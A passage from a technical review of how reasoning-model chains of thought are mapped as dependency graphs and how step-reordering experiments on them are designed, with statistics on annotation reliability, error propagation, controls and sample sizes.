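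*ReasoningFlow*, which a group at the University of Illinois published in June 2026, uses a directed acyclic graph instead. Its arrows may cross, and a step may have several arrows leading into it and several leading out. Every arrow points forwards in the text, so no path can lead back to its starting point.

There are eight types of step. Reasoning derives something new, Planning announces what comes next, and Reflection comments on earlier steps, as in "This seems off". The others are Fact (knowledge from outside the problem), Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion. A separate label, Context, covers the question and any other text from the user. The 14 types of arrow fall into four groups:

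| Group | Types of arrow |
|---|---|
| Reason | *infer* (premise to result), *execute* (plan to the step that carries it out), *restate*, *elaborate-fact*, *exemplify* |
| Plan | *proceed* (a step to the plan it prompts), *verify* (a step to a plan to check it), *decompose* (a plan to a part of it), *backtrack* (a plan to its replacement) |
| Reflect | *positive*, *negative*, *uncertain* (a step to a comment on it) |
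| Validate | *support*, *attack* (a step to a later one that agrees with it or contradicts it) |

All five arrows in the pen chain are of the *infer* type. Three more arrows run from the question to Steps 1 and 2, which need the quantities and prices, and to Step 4, which needs the 10%. That makes eight arrows for five steps, or 1.6 per step. In *ReasoningFlow*'s data, steps average between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming arrows for every combination of model and task, although average trace length ranges from 29 to 456 steps. A step in a long trace therefore seems to draw directly on about as few earlier steps as one in a short trace.

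*ReasoningFlow* requires arrows to point forwards, on the grounds that models write from left to right, as people do in improvised speech. But a model may state an answer and then argue for it. The premises then come after the conclusion, so no arrow can run from them back to it. The graph is therefore poorly suited to showing when an argument is a rationalisation.

### How reliable the arrows are

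Four of *ReasoningFlow*'s authors annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all, with two people working independently on each trace. The traces were answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.885 for the types of step and 0.919 for the arrows, including their types. Many of the disagreements were about whether a sentence such as "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" was reasoning or a plan.

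These figures are high, but the annotators had designed the scheme, and they all worked from one person's division of the traces into steps. People who learned the scheme from its manual and divided the traces themselves would probably agree less.

Google's Gemini models then annotated another 1,260 traces, with 247,700 steps, for about $2,600. Five models had written these traces in answer to 30 problems from AIME 2024 (an American mathematics competition), 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and 24 debating motions. To test the automatic annotation, the researchers compared it with the traces they had annotated by hand, using the F1 score:

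F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best F1 was 0.865 for types of step but only 0.646 for arrows. If precision and recall were both 0.646, for every 100 arrows that people drew, the software would find about 65, miss 35 and add 35 that people did not draw. Some of these mistakes are mild, because an arrow between the right steps counts as wrong if it has the wrong type. On the other hand, the test may understate the errors in the 1,260 traces. It gave the software human-made steps, and technical failures forced the researchers to use a weaker model for the arrows in 289 of the traces, with an F1 of 0.583.

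*ReasoningFlow* also reports a higher figure of 0.869, from 30 traces in which a person corrected the software's output. Someone editing a plausible map may leave in arrows they wouldn't have drawn themselves. The paper acknowledges that annotation from scratch would probably give a lower score, so 0.646 is the safer estimate.

An F1 of 0.646 limits what anyone can learn by comparing the automatic arrows with something else. Even a causal test that recovered exactly the arrows people draw would have an F1 of only 0.646 against the automatic map. So when *ReasoningFlow* compares its arrows with causal measurements, some of the disagreement is bound to come from annotation errors.

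Conclusions about long paths are even less reliable. If the software missed arrows independently, it would capture the whole of a five-arrow path only about 11% of the time. The net effect is hard to predict, because a step may have other routes to the answer and false arrows can create connections that don't exist. Missing arrows are the more serious problem for a reordering experiment, because they can lead a researcher to accept an order that puts a step before its premise, while a false arrow only rules out a valid order.

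### What the maps show about errors

A wrong step has very different consequences depending on whether anything uses it. *ReasoningFlow* had a Gemini model judge whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was correct. It then followed the arrows from each erroneous step to see whether they reached the final answer:

| Model and task | Errors | No path to the answer | Fed a correct answer | Fed a wrong answer |
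|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B, AIME | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GPQA | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
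| DeepSeek-V3, AIME | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPQA | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The first three models are reasoning models. Averaged over their six rows, 79.6% of erroneous steps never connected to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a correct answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. This average weights each row equally, although one has 61 errors and another has 3,398. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives similar figures of 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. In three of the four rows for ordinary models, most errors connected to the answer. These figures cover only erroneous steps, so they don't show what share of all steps is unused.

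Missing arrows could have inflated the share of unconnected errors. The researchers checked 30 of these errors by hand and found a missing arrow in three, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. They also had GPT-5.1 redraw the arrows in DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The unconnected share changed only from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share of errors feeding into a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors have no path to the answer therefore looks solid, but how the remaining errors divide is uncertain. On inspection, 30 of 153 steps that the judge had labeled as errors turned out not to be errors.

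A model can make an error and still reach the correct answer in more than one way. On a multiple-choice question, it may get an intermediate value slightly wrong and still pick the right option. It may also write 12 × 3 = 35 and then give the correct total, 76. In that case a reader would still draw an arrow from Step 1 to Step 3, although the model evidently didn't use the 35.

Reasoning models also check their work as they go. *ReasoningFlow* counts 19.1 local verifications per trace, in which a model checks a step partway through, compared with 6.1 checks of a complete answer. Many local verifications confirm the step rather than correct it. When a model explicitly corrected itself, the new statement was right 84% of the time and the old one 64%, so models evidently replaced many statements that had been right. The new statements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20%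 against 5%).

The shape of the graph depends more on the task than on the model. Chains of inference are especially common in mathematics. In the debating traces, one plan often follows another ("First, ... Second, ...") as the model works through a list of separate arguments. These lists resemble the film review, so they probably have many more valid reorderings than a mathematical derivation of the same length.

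### Why an unconnected step need not be filler

Of the 30 unconnected errors the researchers inspected, 40% belonged to an approach the model abandoned, 33% were mistakes it corrected, and 10% followed from an assumption it later rejected. Another 7% were irrelevant facts, and the remaining 10% were the cases with missing arrows.

Abandoned work can still influence what comes next. Suppose a model starts the pen problem with "10% off 20 pens leaves 18 pens", corrects itself by applying the discount to the price, and then writes the usual five steps. None of the answer's premises come from the false start. But the mistake may have led the model to reread the question, and without it the model might have made an error later.

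A check that follows an answer is another example. It serves a purpose even when the answer doesn't use it as a premise, because the answer could change if the check fails. Belkhiter and colleagues sorted steps into 13 roles and asked models for their best answer after every step. In traces that ended correctly, the models could give the right answer, on average, within the first third of the steps. Restatements of the problem and recalled definitions were more common before that point, while checks and conclusions were more common after it.

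A model's comments on its own steps, such as "I'm not sure", also help predict whether those steps are correct. In *ReasoningFlow*'s mathematics and science traces, steps were correct 78.1% of the time if the model commented on them positively, 66.2% if it expressed uncertainty, and 45.6% if it commented negatively. Testing whether the rest of the trace depends on such comments requires removing or changing them.

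### Trees, strength scores and graphs from a prompt

In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turn reasoning traces into trees with a tool called LCoT2Tree. A language model first writes a short outline of the trace. The tool then cuts the trace at cues such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the model matches each piece to one or more points in the outline. The model also labels each piece as a continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification of the previous one. If a piece is further along in the outline than the previous piece, the tool places it below that piece in the tree. Otherwise, the piece starts a new branch from an earlier level.

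This makes backtracking easy to see, but each node in a tree has only one parent, so Step 3 of the pen chain couldn't have both Step 1 and Step 2 as parents. The tree also records progress through the outline rather than the premises each step uses. The trees have mainly been used to predict whether an answer is correct. A neural network given the trees was, on average, 5.6 percentage points more accurate at this than a method that used only the length of the trace.

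Banfi and colleagues use graphs with more information on each arrow. For every pair of steps, Llama 3.1 8B assigns a relation (inference, background, observation, meta-reflection, repetition or none) and a strength from 0 to 10. The top scores are for steps that follow necessarily from one earlier step alone. Step 3 of the pen chain needs two premises, so neither of its arrows should score above 8, even though both premises are necessary. A low strength therefore doesn't mean that the earlier step is dispensable.

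They checked 95 of these relations against the majority vote of two people and a Claude model, and found 85.3% agreement (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is encouraging, but the same method of asking about one pair at a time led GPT-4o to count indirect premises. The software also merges steps that repeat each other, which can create loops. A graph with a loop has no valid order until someone removes one of the loop's arrows.

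On GPQA, these graphs predicted the correctness of one small reasoning model's answers with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for LCoT2Tree and 65.9% for length alone. The network gave more weight to early planning in correct traces, and to steps that combined many threads in incorrect ones. Banfi and colleagues point out that this association doesn't show that those steps caused the errors.

The quickest method is to ask a language model for the whole graph in one prompt. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* does this for five traces of the same problem and then merges the graphs. Within a trace, each arrow's weight is 70% the model's stated confidence and 30% the overlap in wording between the two steps. The software averages the weights over the five traces and deletes any arrow whose average is below 0.3. An arrow that appears in only one trace is always deleted, because its average can't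 exceed 0.2. The software then breaks any loops at their weakest arrow, puts the steps in an order that respects the remaining arrows, and has a model write a new solution.

Merging helps produce a better solution because mistakes tend to differ between traces. It's less useful for studying the structure of a single trace, since the merged graph may leave out the arrows that make that trace unusual.

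### Whether "wait" tracks correctness

Counting words takes much less work than drawing a graph, and words such as "wait" and "therefore" have some relation to correctness. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely reasoning models were to begin a new paragraph with each word. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average probability for "Wait" was 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. For "Therefore", the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. In QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" had the largest gap, with 7.8% in correct traces and 17.8% in incorrect ones.

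The pattern was similar in distilled models of three sizes but varied with training method. Even the word "The" was associated with correct answers in one model and incorrect answers in another. Harder questions probably cause both more hesitation and more wrong answers, which could explain much of the association even if "wait" doesn't cause errors.

Hwang and colleagues also cut traces short at various points and measured the probability of the correct answer. It often jumped instead of rising gradually. A "wait" before the jump tended to introduce a new idea or a revision, as in "Wait, but actually", while one after it usually introduced a check of an answer the model had already reached. Counting how often the word appears does not distinguish these uses.

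The researchers tested whether the words mattered by preventing each model from using words on its own list. Suppressing words associated with incorrect answers reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3% in the distilled model and from 74.7% to 70.1% in QwQ-32B, whose list included "alternatively" but not "wait". Suppressing words associated with correct answers reduced accuracy less, to 80.2% and 73.2%. Suppressing either group raised accuracy in a third model, s1.1-32B, which had learned from only about a thousand example traces. Suppressing the lists that included "wait" lowered accuracy in the distilled model but raised it slightly in s1.1-32B. Because the experiment suppressed whole groups of words, it can't show what any single "wait" contributed.

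## Designing a reordering test

In a reordering test, a researcher reorders the steps of a finished reasoning chain, gives it back to the model and records whether the answer changes. A random shuffle is hard to interpret because the answer may change if the shuffle broke a derivation, but also if the text now looks odd or the model's answers vary from run to run. Most of the design choices below help distinguish these causes.

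### Which reorderings should matter

A reordering is valid if every step comes after the steps it uses. Of the 120 possible orders, 2 are valid for the pen chain and all 120 are valid for the film observations. The pen problem is therefore the only one of the two where a shuffle can change the answer by breaking a derivation.

The most useful comparison is between valid and invalid reorderings of the same chain. Both are unfamiliar to the model, but only the invalid ones put a step before its premises. If both reduce performance equally, the model is probably reacting to unfamiliar text or to the positions of particular lines.

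*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) generates valid reorderings for training models. GPT-4o-mini writes solutions to logic problems and lists the earlier steps that each step uses. A program first places all the steps that use no others, in every possible order. It then does the same for the steps whose premises are now in place, and repeats this until every step is placed.

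This is fine for producing training data, but as described it misses some valid orders. Suppose a model handles each colour of pen separately and writes, in order, the red subtotal, the discounted red subtotal, the blue subtotal, the discounted blue subtotal, and the sum. The program finds only the four of the six valid orders that put both subtotals before both discounts, so it misses the order the model used. To find all six, it would have to choose one available step at a time and update the list of available steps after each choice.

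The check for dependencies should also include indirect ones. He and colleagues call two steps order-invariant if neither is among the other's prerequisites. If the prerequisite lists contain only the steps used directly, Steps 1 and 4 of the pen chain count as order-invariant. Swapping them still breaks the chain, because Step 4 depends on Step 3, which depends on Step 1.

Even a correct procedure can treat some invalid reorderings as valid, because the graph may have missing arrows. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain. It reordered solutions to mathematics problems within the limits set by a dependency graph and used unrestricted random shuffles as a comparison. Three annotators judged a sample of the supposedly valid reorderings and found that 11.3% no longer made sense as reasoning. If those reorderings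 do as much damage as deliberately invalid ones, the measured gap between valid and invalid will be about 11% too small. Having people read a sample is an easy way to estimate the size of this problem.

Invalid orders also differ in how much they break. A random shuffle reverses any given arrow half the time, so on average it reverses 2.5 of the pen chain's 5 arrows. The 120 orders divide up as follows:

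| Arrows reversed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 2 | 14 | 44 | 44 | 14 | 2 |

This suggests extending the comparison of valid and invalid orders by plotting the change in the answer against the number of reversed arrows. The change should grow with that number if the model needs each premise before the step that uses it, and stay flat if the model only looks for a line that contains the answer. Picking similar numbers of orders from each column would be more efficient than shuffling at random, since nearly three-quarters of random shuffles reverse two or three arrows and only one in 60 reverses none.

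Some valid orders are harder to follow than others. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) treats a formal proof as a dependency graph with several valid orders, and looks for those that keep each step close to the steps it uses. One of its measures is the mean distance between steps joined by an arrow in the graph. In the colour-by-colour chain, that distance is 1.5 lines if the model finishes one colour before starting the other, and 1.75 if it writes both subtotals first. In a trace of several hundred steps, a valid order could put a result hundreds of lines before its use, and a model might go wrong because of that distance.

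### How far to shuffle

Kendall's tau measures how much of the original order survives. For every pair of steps, the researcher checks whether the step that came first originally still comes first. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs swap, and there are n steps,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The pen chain has 10 pairs of steps. In the original order, τ = 1. Swapping two neighbouring steps flips the order of one pair, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Reversing the whole chain flips all 10, so τ = −1. Random shuffles have an average τ of 0.

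Tau takes no account of which steps use which, so it can disagree with the number of reversed arrows:

| Order of the pen steps | Arrows reversed | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | −1 |

The second and third orders are equally far from the original order by τ, but only the third puts a step before its premise. Valid orders tend to be closer to the original than invalid ones, so they might do less damage for that reason alone. Comparing pairs with the same τ removes that difference, though this is a suggestion rather than a published design.

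Yu and colleagues use τ to ensure that their shuffles are thorough. They draw random orders until one has a τ of 0.3 or less, and if 200 draws fail, they keep the order with the lowest τ. They also leave out chains with fewer than four steps. For a five-step chain, 91 of the 120 orders pass. The cut-off excludes both valid orders of the pen chain, but some valid orders of other chains pass. In the colour-by-colour chain, moving the two blue lines ahead of the two red ones gives a valid order with a τ of 0.2. The reversed film list is also valid and has a τ of −1.

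In long traces, the cut-off for a severe shuffle (τ below 0.3) excludes almost no random shuffles. The τ of a random shuffle varies less as the number of steps grows. With 40 steps, its standard deviation is about 0.11, so more than 99% of random shuffles fall below the cut-off. To test mild disorder in a long trace, a researcher has to construct it, for example by swapping a few neighbouring steps or moving one block of steps.

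If the shuffled lines still begin "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, a model can use the labels to recover the original order. Removing them from both the original and the shuffled chain prevents this. The test could also include a condition that keeps the last step in place, which leaves 24 orders of the other four pen steps. A full shuffle usually moves the line with the answer away from the end, where a model may rely on it being. Keeping the last step in place separates the effect of moving the answer from the effect of scrambling the derivation.

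### What to measure

The simplest outcome to measure is whether the answer changes. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, so it works on commercial models. Basu and Chakraborty shuffled the sentences of each chain three times and counted how often the answer changed, for both film reviews and school mathematics. They dropped sentences shorter than 15 characters and excluded chains with fewer than two steps. The length rule removes fragments of text, but it can also remove whole arithmetic steps. Without its label, "36 + 40 = 76." has only 13 characters, and the rule would delete three of the five steps in the pen example.

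A reordering test also needs a baseline for how often answers change without a shuffle. Software usually picks each token partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so a model can give different answers after the same chain. Suppose the answer changes after 12% of shuffles, but also after 9% of reruns with the original chain. Then only about 3 of the 12 percentage points are due to the shuffle. Rerunning the original chain is a suggested control, but an experimenter who samples answers needs something like it. Basu and Chakraborty avoid the problem in their formal analysis by assuming a temperature of 0, at which the same input always gives the same answer.

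Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under study. A model that gives the right answer 51% of the time will give it every time at a temperature of 0, and a reordering that slightly lowers that percentage could then make it wrong every time.

The second option is accuracy, which shows whether shuffling makes the model worse, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10% of traces go from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers changed. Accuracy can also mislead if the researcher keeps only traces that ended correctly. Some of those answers were correct by chance, so accuracy would fall on a second run even with the steps in order. The rerun of the original chain solves this problem as well.

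The third option is the probability of the original answer, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer itself. Yu and colleagues define an order-sensitivity score for CRoS, a training method from October 2026:

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) × Σ ℓ(s̃ⱼ).

Here s is the original chain, s̃₁ to s̃ₘ are M shuffled versions of it, and ℓ is the mean log-probability per token of the original answer, given the question and the chain. The method treats each non-empty line as a step, uses two shuffles per chain (M = 2), and computes the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model.

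Suppose the answer to the film question is the single token "favourable", with a probability of 0.90 after the original list and 0.60 and 0.40 after two shuffles. The natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.51 and −0.92, so F is about 0.61, which means the answer is about 1.8 times as likely after the original list as after a typical shuffle. A score of 0 means that order made no difference on average, and a negative score means that shuffling made the original answer more likely.

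Averaging an answer's log-probability over its tokens keeps long answers from dominating, but it can understate an effect on them. If a shuffle halves the probability of the first token in a three-token answer and leaves the others unchanged, the log-probability of the whole answer falls by 0.69, but the mean falls by only 0.23. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between chains for the same question.

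To check that their order-sensitivity score responds to order and not to content, Yu and colleagues inserted a sentence that gave away the answer at different places in the chain. Their score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 depending on the place, compared with 0.25 to 0.68 for a test that truncates the chain and 0.36 to 0.54 for one that inserts errors. They conclude that their score is more stable. Its range is the narrowest in absolute terms, but the three scores are on different scales. The increase from lowest to highest value was 71% for their score, 172% for truncation and 50% for inserted errors, so it is less clear that their score is more stable.

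A low F can also mean that the chain made little difference in any order. If the model gives "favourable" a probability of 0.89 without any chain, the chain can add little, so shuffling has little benefit to remove. One remedy, again a suggestion, is to report the share of the chain's benefit that shuffling removes. If the chain raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and shuffling lowers it to 74%, shuffling has removed a fifth of the benefit.

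The relevant measure here is the probability of the answer, not of the whole trace, because shuffling can make a trace less probable under the model without making the answer any less likely. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) also shuffles the sentences of traces, but it studies how well a model's confidence in whole traces helps to choose the best of several.

None of the three outcomes can show that a model's internal states don't reflect order. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the rules in a question without changing the correct answer. It finds that, among 16 models, the more accurate ones distinguish the orders more clearly in their internal states, even though they reach the same answer.

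### Free generation or a forced answer

The result of a reordering test can depend heavily on how much the model can write between reading the altered chain and giving its answer. In free generation, the model can keep writing before it answers. With a forced answer, the researcher supplies the beginning of a sentence and the model has to complete it immediately. Chen and colleagues used "Thus, the answer is" for mathematics and science questions.

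A reordering test should make the model answer immediately after the chain, so that it can't solve the problem afresh. One study showed why by giving models no chain at all on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Over ten attempts per problem, the open model OLMo-3.1-32B got 28.33% right in free generation and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.33%. Both got 0% when forced to answer at once, so they had been solving the problems during free generation. If DeepSeek had scored 40% in free generation after a shuffled chain, nobody could tell whether the chain had contributed anything.

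Chen and colleagues did the same for GPQA-Diamond and for CodeElo, a set of programming problems. This is the accuracy without a chain:

| Benchmark and readout | OLMo | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, free | 28.33% | 7.00% | 46.33% |
| AIME 2025, forced | 0.00% | 4.00% | 0.00% |
| GPQA-Diamond, free | 32.32% | 48.48% | 67.17% |
| GPQA-Diamond, forced | 35.86% | 44.44% | 46.97% |
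| CodeElo, free | 49.01% | 23.20% | 4.17% |
| CodeElo, forced | 7.64% | 21.81% | 0.00% |

Forcing an answer works best when the answer is short and hard to guess. GPQA-Diamond offers four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the forced models did better than that. This leaves less room for a chain to improve accuracy, and so less for a shuffle to reduce it. On CodeElo, GPT-OSS did nearly as well when forced. The answer to a programming problem is a whole program, and a model can work out much of the problem while writing it.

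The two readouts gave accuracies within about 1.1 points of each other on intact chains for every model and benchmark. This comparison is a useful check before any shuffling, because if forcing lowers accuracy on intact chains, the prompt itself is causing the drop.

Forcing an answer is better for finding out what a model can take from the chain, but people don't use these models that way. Free generation shows whether scrambling does any harm in practice, since a model with room to write may repair a scrambled chain. An experimenter could run both and record how much the model writes after the chain. If a model reaches the same answer but writes five times as much after a shuffle, the order made a difference.

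The experimenter must also choose which model reads the chain. Chen and colleagues had each model read its own chains. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, also gave models chains written by other models. Testing a model on another model's chain can show that the order of a text matters to readers in general, but it provides little evidence about the model that wrote the chain.

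### Controls

The no-chain condition shows what a model can do unaided, but it also makes the prompt much shorter, so a control of the same length as the chain is useful. Chen and colleagues replaced every word in the chain with one drawn at random from that chain, in proportion to how often each word occurred. On AIME 2025, forced accuracy was 0.00% for OLMo, 3.33% for GPT-OSS and 2.67% for DeepSeek, close to the accuracy with no chain. When they used random tokens instead, GPT-OSS scored 12.54%, compared with 4.00% for no chain. Meaningless text evidently doesn't always have the same effect as no text, so it's worth testing both.

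A finished chain usually contains the answer, and a model that copies it will seem unaffected by reordering. Chen and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with a block character. Wang and Wei instead deleted the sentences that stated an answer, which made up roughly 3% to 11% of the words. In a separate test, they cut longer and longer pieces from the end of the chain, in case the last few sentences implied the conclusion.

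If the answer to a problem is 36, masking every 36 in the chain may also remove an intermediate result. Masking the correct answer also leaves the model's own answer visible if the model was wrong. This matters little when the study measures accuracy, but a study of whether answers change should mask whatever answer the model gave. Both kinds of study need to mask the original chain in the same way as the shuffled one. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of hiding the answer with the effect of moving the steps.

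A chain may also help merely by being about the right subject. Wang and Wei tested this with Wikipedia passages that matched each chain in topic and approximate length, and these gave almost no benefit. For a stricter control, we suggest the chain from another problem of the same kind, such as one about pens at different prices. Unlike a Wikipedia passage, it has the form of a worked solution. It also tests copying directly, because the experimenter can count how often the model gives the other problem's answer.

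Finally, a model may cope well with shuffled text of any kind. Wang and Wei applied one of their shuffling methods to the question instead of the chain. They shuffled blocks of a few words, then increased the block size until half of the lost accuracy came back. Reaching that point took much larger blocks for questions than for chains, so the tolerance they had found for shuffled chains was not just a general tolerance for shuffled text.

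The matching control for an experiment that shuffles whole reasoning steps is to shuffle whole sentences of the question. The researcher should check that the new order keeps the question's meaning, as it does when a sentence about blue pens moves ahead of one about red pens. Removing the question altogether serves a different purpose, because the model then has only the reasoning chain to work from.

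### Paired tests and repeated shuffles

Each trace appears once in its original order and once shuffled, so the data come in pairs. If each outcome is scored as right or wrong, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. It compares b, the number of traces that go from right to wrong, with c, the number that go from wrong to right. If shuffling has no effect on accuracy, each changed trace is equally likely to have changed in either direction.

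*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which two methods attempt the same 20 problems. Both succeed on 7, both fail on 4, only the first succeeds on 8, and only the second succeeds on 1. The difference in accuracy is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points, but the significance test uses only the 9 problems on which the methods differ. Nine tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 about 3.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold.

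This exact calculation is suitable for small numbers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it when fewer than 25 pairs differ, and otherwise uses the approximation

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Log-probabilities are graded scores, so they need a different test from right-or-wrong answers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) recommends the paired bootstrap for such scores, which resamples the problems many times, with replacement, to see how much the average difference varies.

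One shuffle of a trace may be harmless and another destructive, so a single shuffle per trace gives a noisy result. Averaging several shuffles of the same trace reduces the noise, but the experimenter shouldn't count them as separate traces. Miller makes this point about repeated answers to one question. In his example, answers are scored right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is evenly spread. Going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

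Adding shuffles should have similarly diminishing returns, although the figures will differ. A handful per trace is probably enough, and after that it's better to add problems. Averaging over several shuffles makes each trace's outcome a fraction, so the paired bootstrap is more suitable than McNemar's test.

### Many traces from few problems

Several traces from one problem aren't independent either. If a problem is easy, the model may get it right in all ten traces whatever order they are in. The design effect shows how much this matters:

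design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of traces per problem and ICC is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if traces from the same problem are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of traces by the design effect gives the number of independent traces they are worth.

Chen and colleagues had ten traces for each of the 30 AIME problems. They report a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points, which assumes that all 300 traces are independent. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5. The 300 traces would then provide as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the standard error could be as large as 6.8 points. These standard errors apply to a single accuracy figure. For the difference between original and shuffled chains, the relevant ICC is that of the differences, which may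 be much smaller.

Repetitions of the same task can be highly correlated even when the analysis uses paired differences. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), each task had 13 repetitions, and the design effect for paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes. At the upper end, 13 repetitions gave barely more information than one independent observation. The analysis therefore treats the 36 tasks as the sample. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

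Wang and Wei used many questions rather than many traces per question. For their main multiple-choice tests, they pooled three random samples of 500 examples and applied McNemar's test to the 1,500 pairs. Those pairs are a much stronger basis than 30 problems, as long as few questions appear in more than one sample.

### How many traces a test needs

An experimenter can work out the necessary sample size in advance. Kotawala gives the standard formula for paired comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of independent pairs is

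N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where δ is the difference in accuracy and σ² is the variance of the paired differences. For right-or-wrong outcomes, σ² is the share of traces that change in either direction, minus δ².

Suppose shuffling turns 10% of traces from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Then δ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.15 − 0.0025 = 0.1475, so

N = 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.0025 ≈ 464.

The experiment needs 464 traces if each comes from a different problem. With ten traces per problem and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it needs 5.5 times as many, or about 2,550 traces from 255 problems.

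The same calculation can also give the smallest fall that a fixed sample can reliably detect. If 15% of traces change, this is about 14 points for 300 traces from 30 problems when the ICC is 0.5. Even with an ICC of 0, it is about 6 points.

The required sample size depends heavily on how many answers change. Kotawala calculates it for two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results. The difference is again 5 points, but the test needs 1,028 pairs because the models' outcomes differ about a third of the time. Two versions of the same trace will usually agree more often than that. Kotawala also warns that several popular calculators are designed for unpaired data. Adjusting their output for the correlation in the obvious way gives about half the number required.

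An experimenter who expects order to make no difference needs an even larger sample. A test may find no significant effect only because its sample was too small, so a confidence interval is more informative. If 10% of traces change and the changes roughly cancel out, a 95% interval of plus or minus 1 point requires 1.96² × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 3,840 traces from separate problems. AIME 2025, with 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond, with 198, are both far too small.

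## What happens when reasoning steps are reordered

Shuffling the steps of a finished chain of thought usually has little effect on the answer a model draws from it, but shuffling the steps in the chains a model is trained on has a large effect. A likely reason is that order matters mostly while a model is learning to reason or writing a chain, and much less once the chain contains every result. Order can still matter in finished chains, mainly in programming problems and when the model is given the equations without the words between them.

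### Finished chains

Chen and colleagues gave three models their own chains back in scrambled form and forced an immediate answer. They shuffled whole lines, the words within each line, all the words in the chain, or all the tokens. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Benchmark and model | In order | Lines | Words within lines | All words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, OLMo | 78.0 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
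| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS | 91.3 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 62.2 | 3.3 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek | 88.7 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 16.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, OLMo | 58.1 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS | 71.2 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| CodeElo, OLMo | 55.9 | 46.3 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 12.8 |
| CodeElo, GPT-OSS | 50.3 | 43.4 | 36.0 | 31.1 | 27.5 |
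| CodeElo, DeepSeek | 63.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 27.2 | 20.8 |

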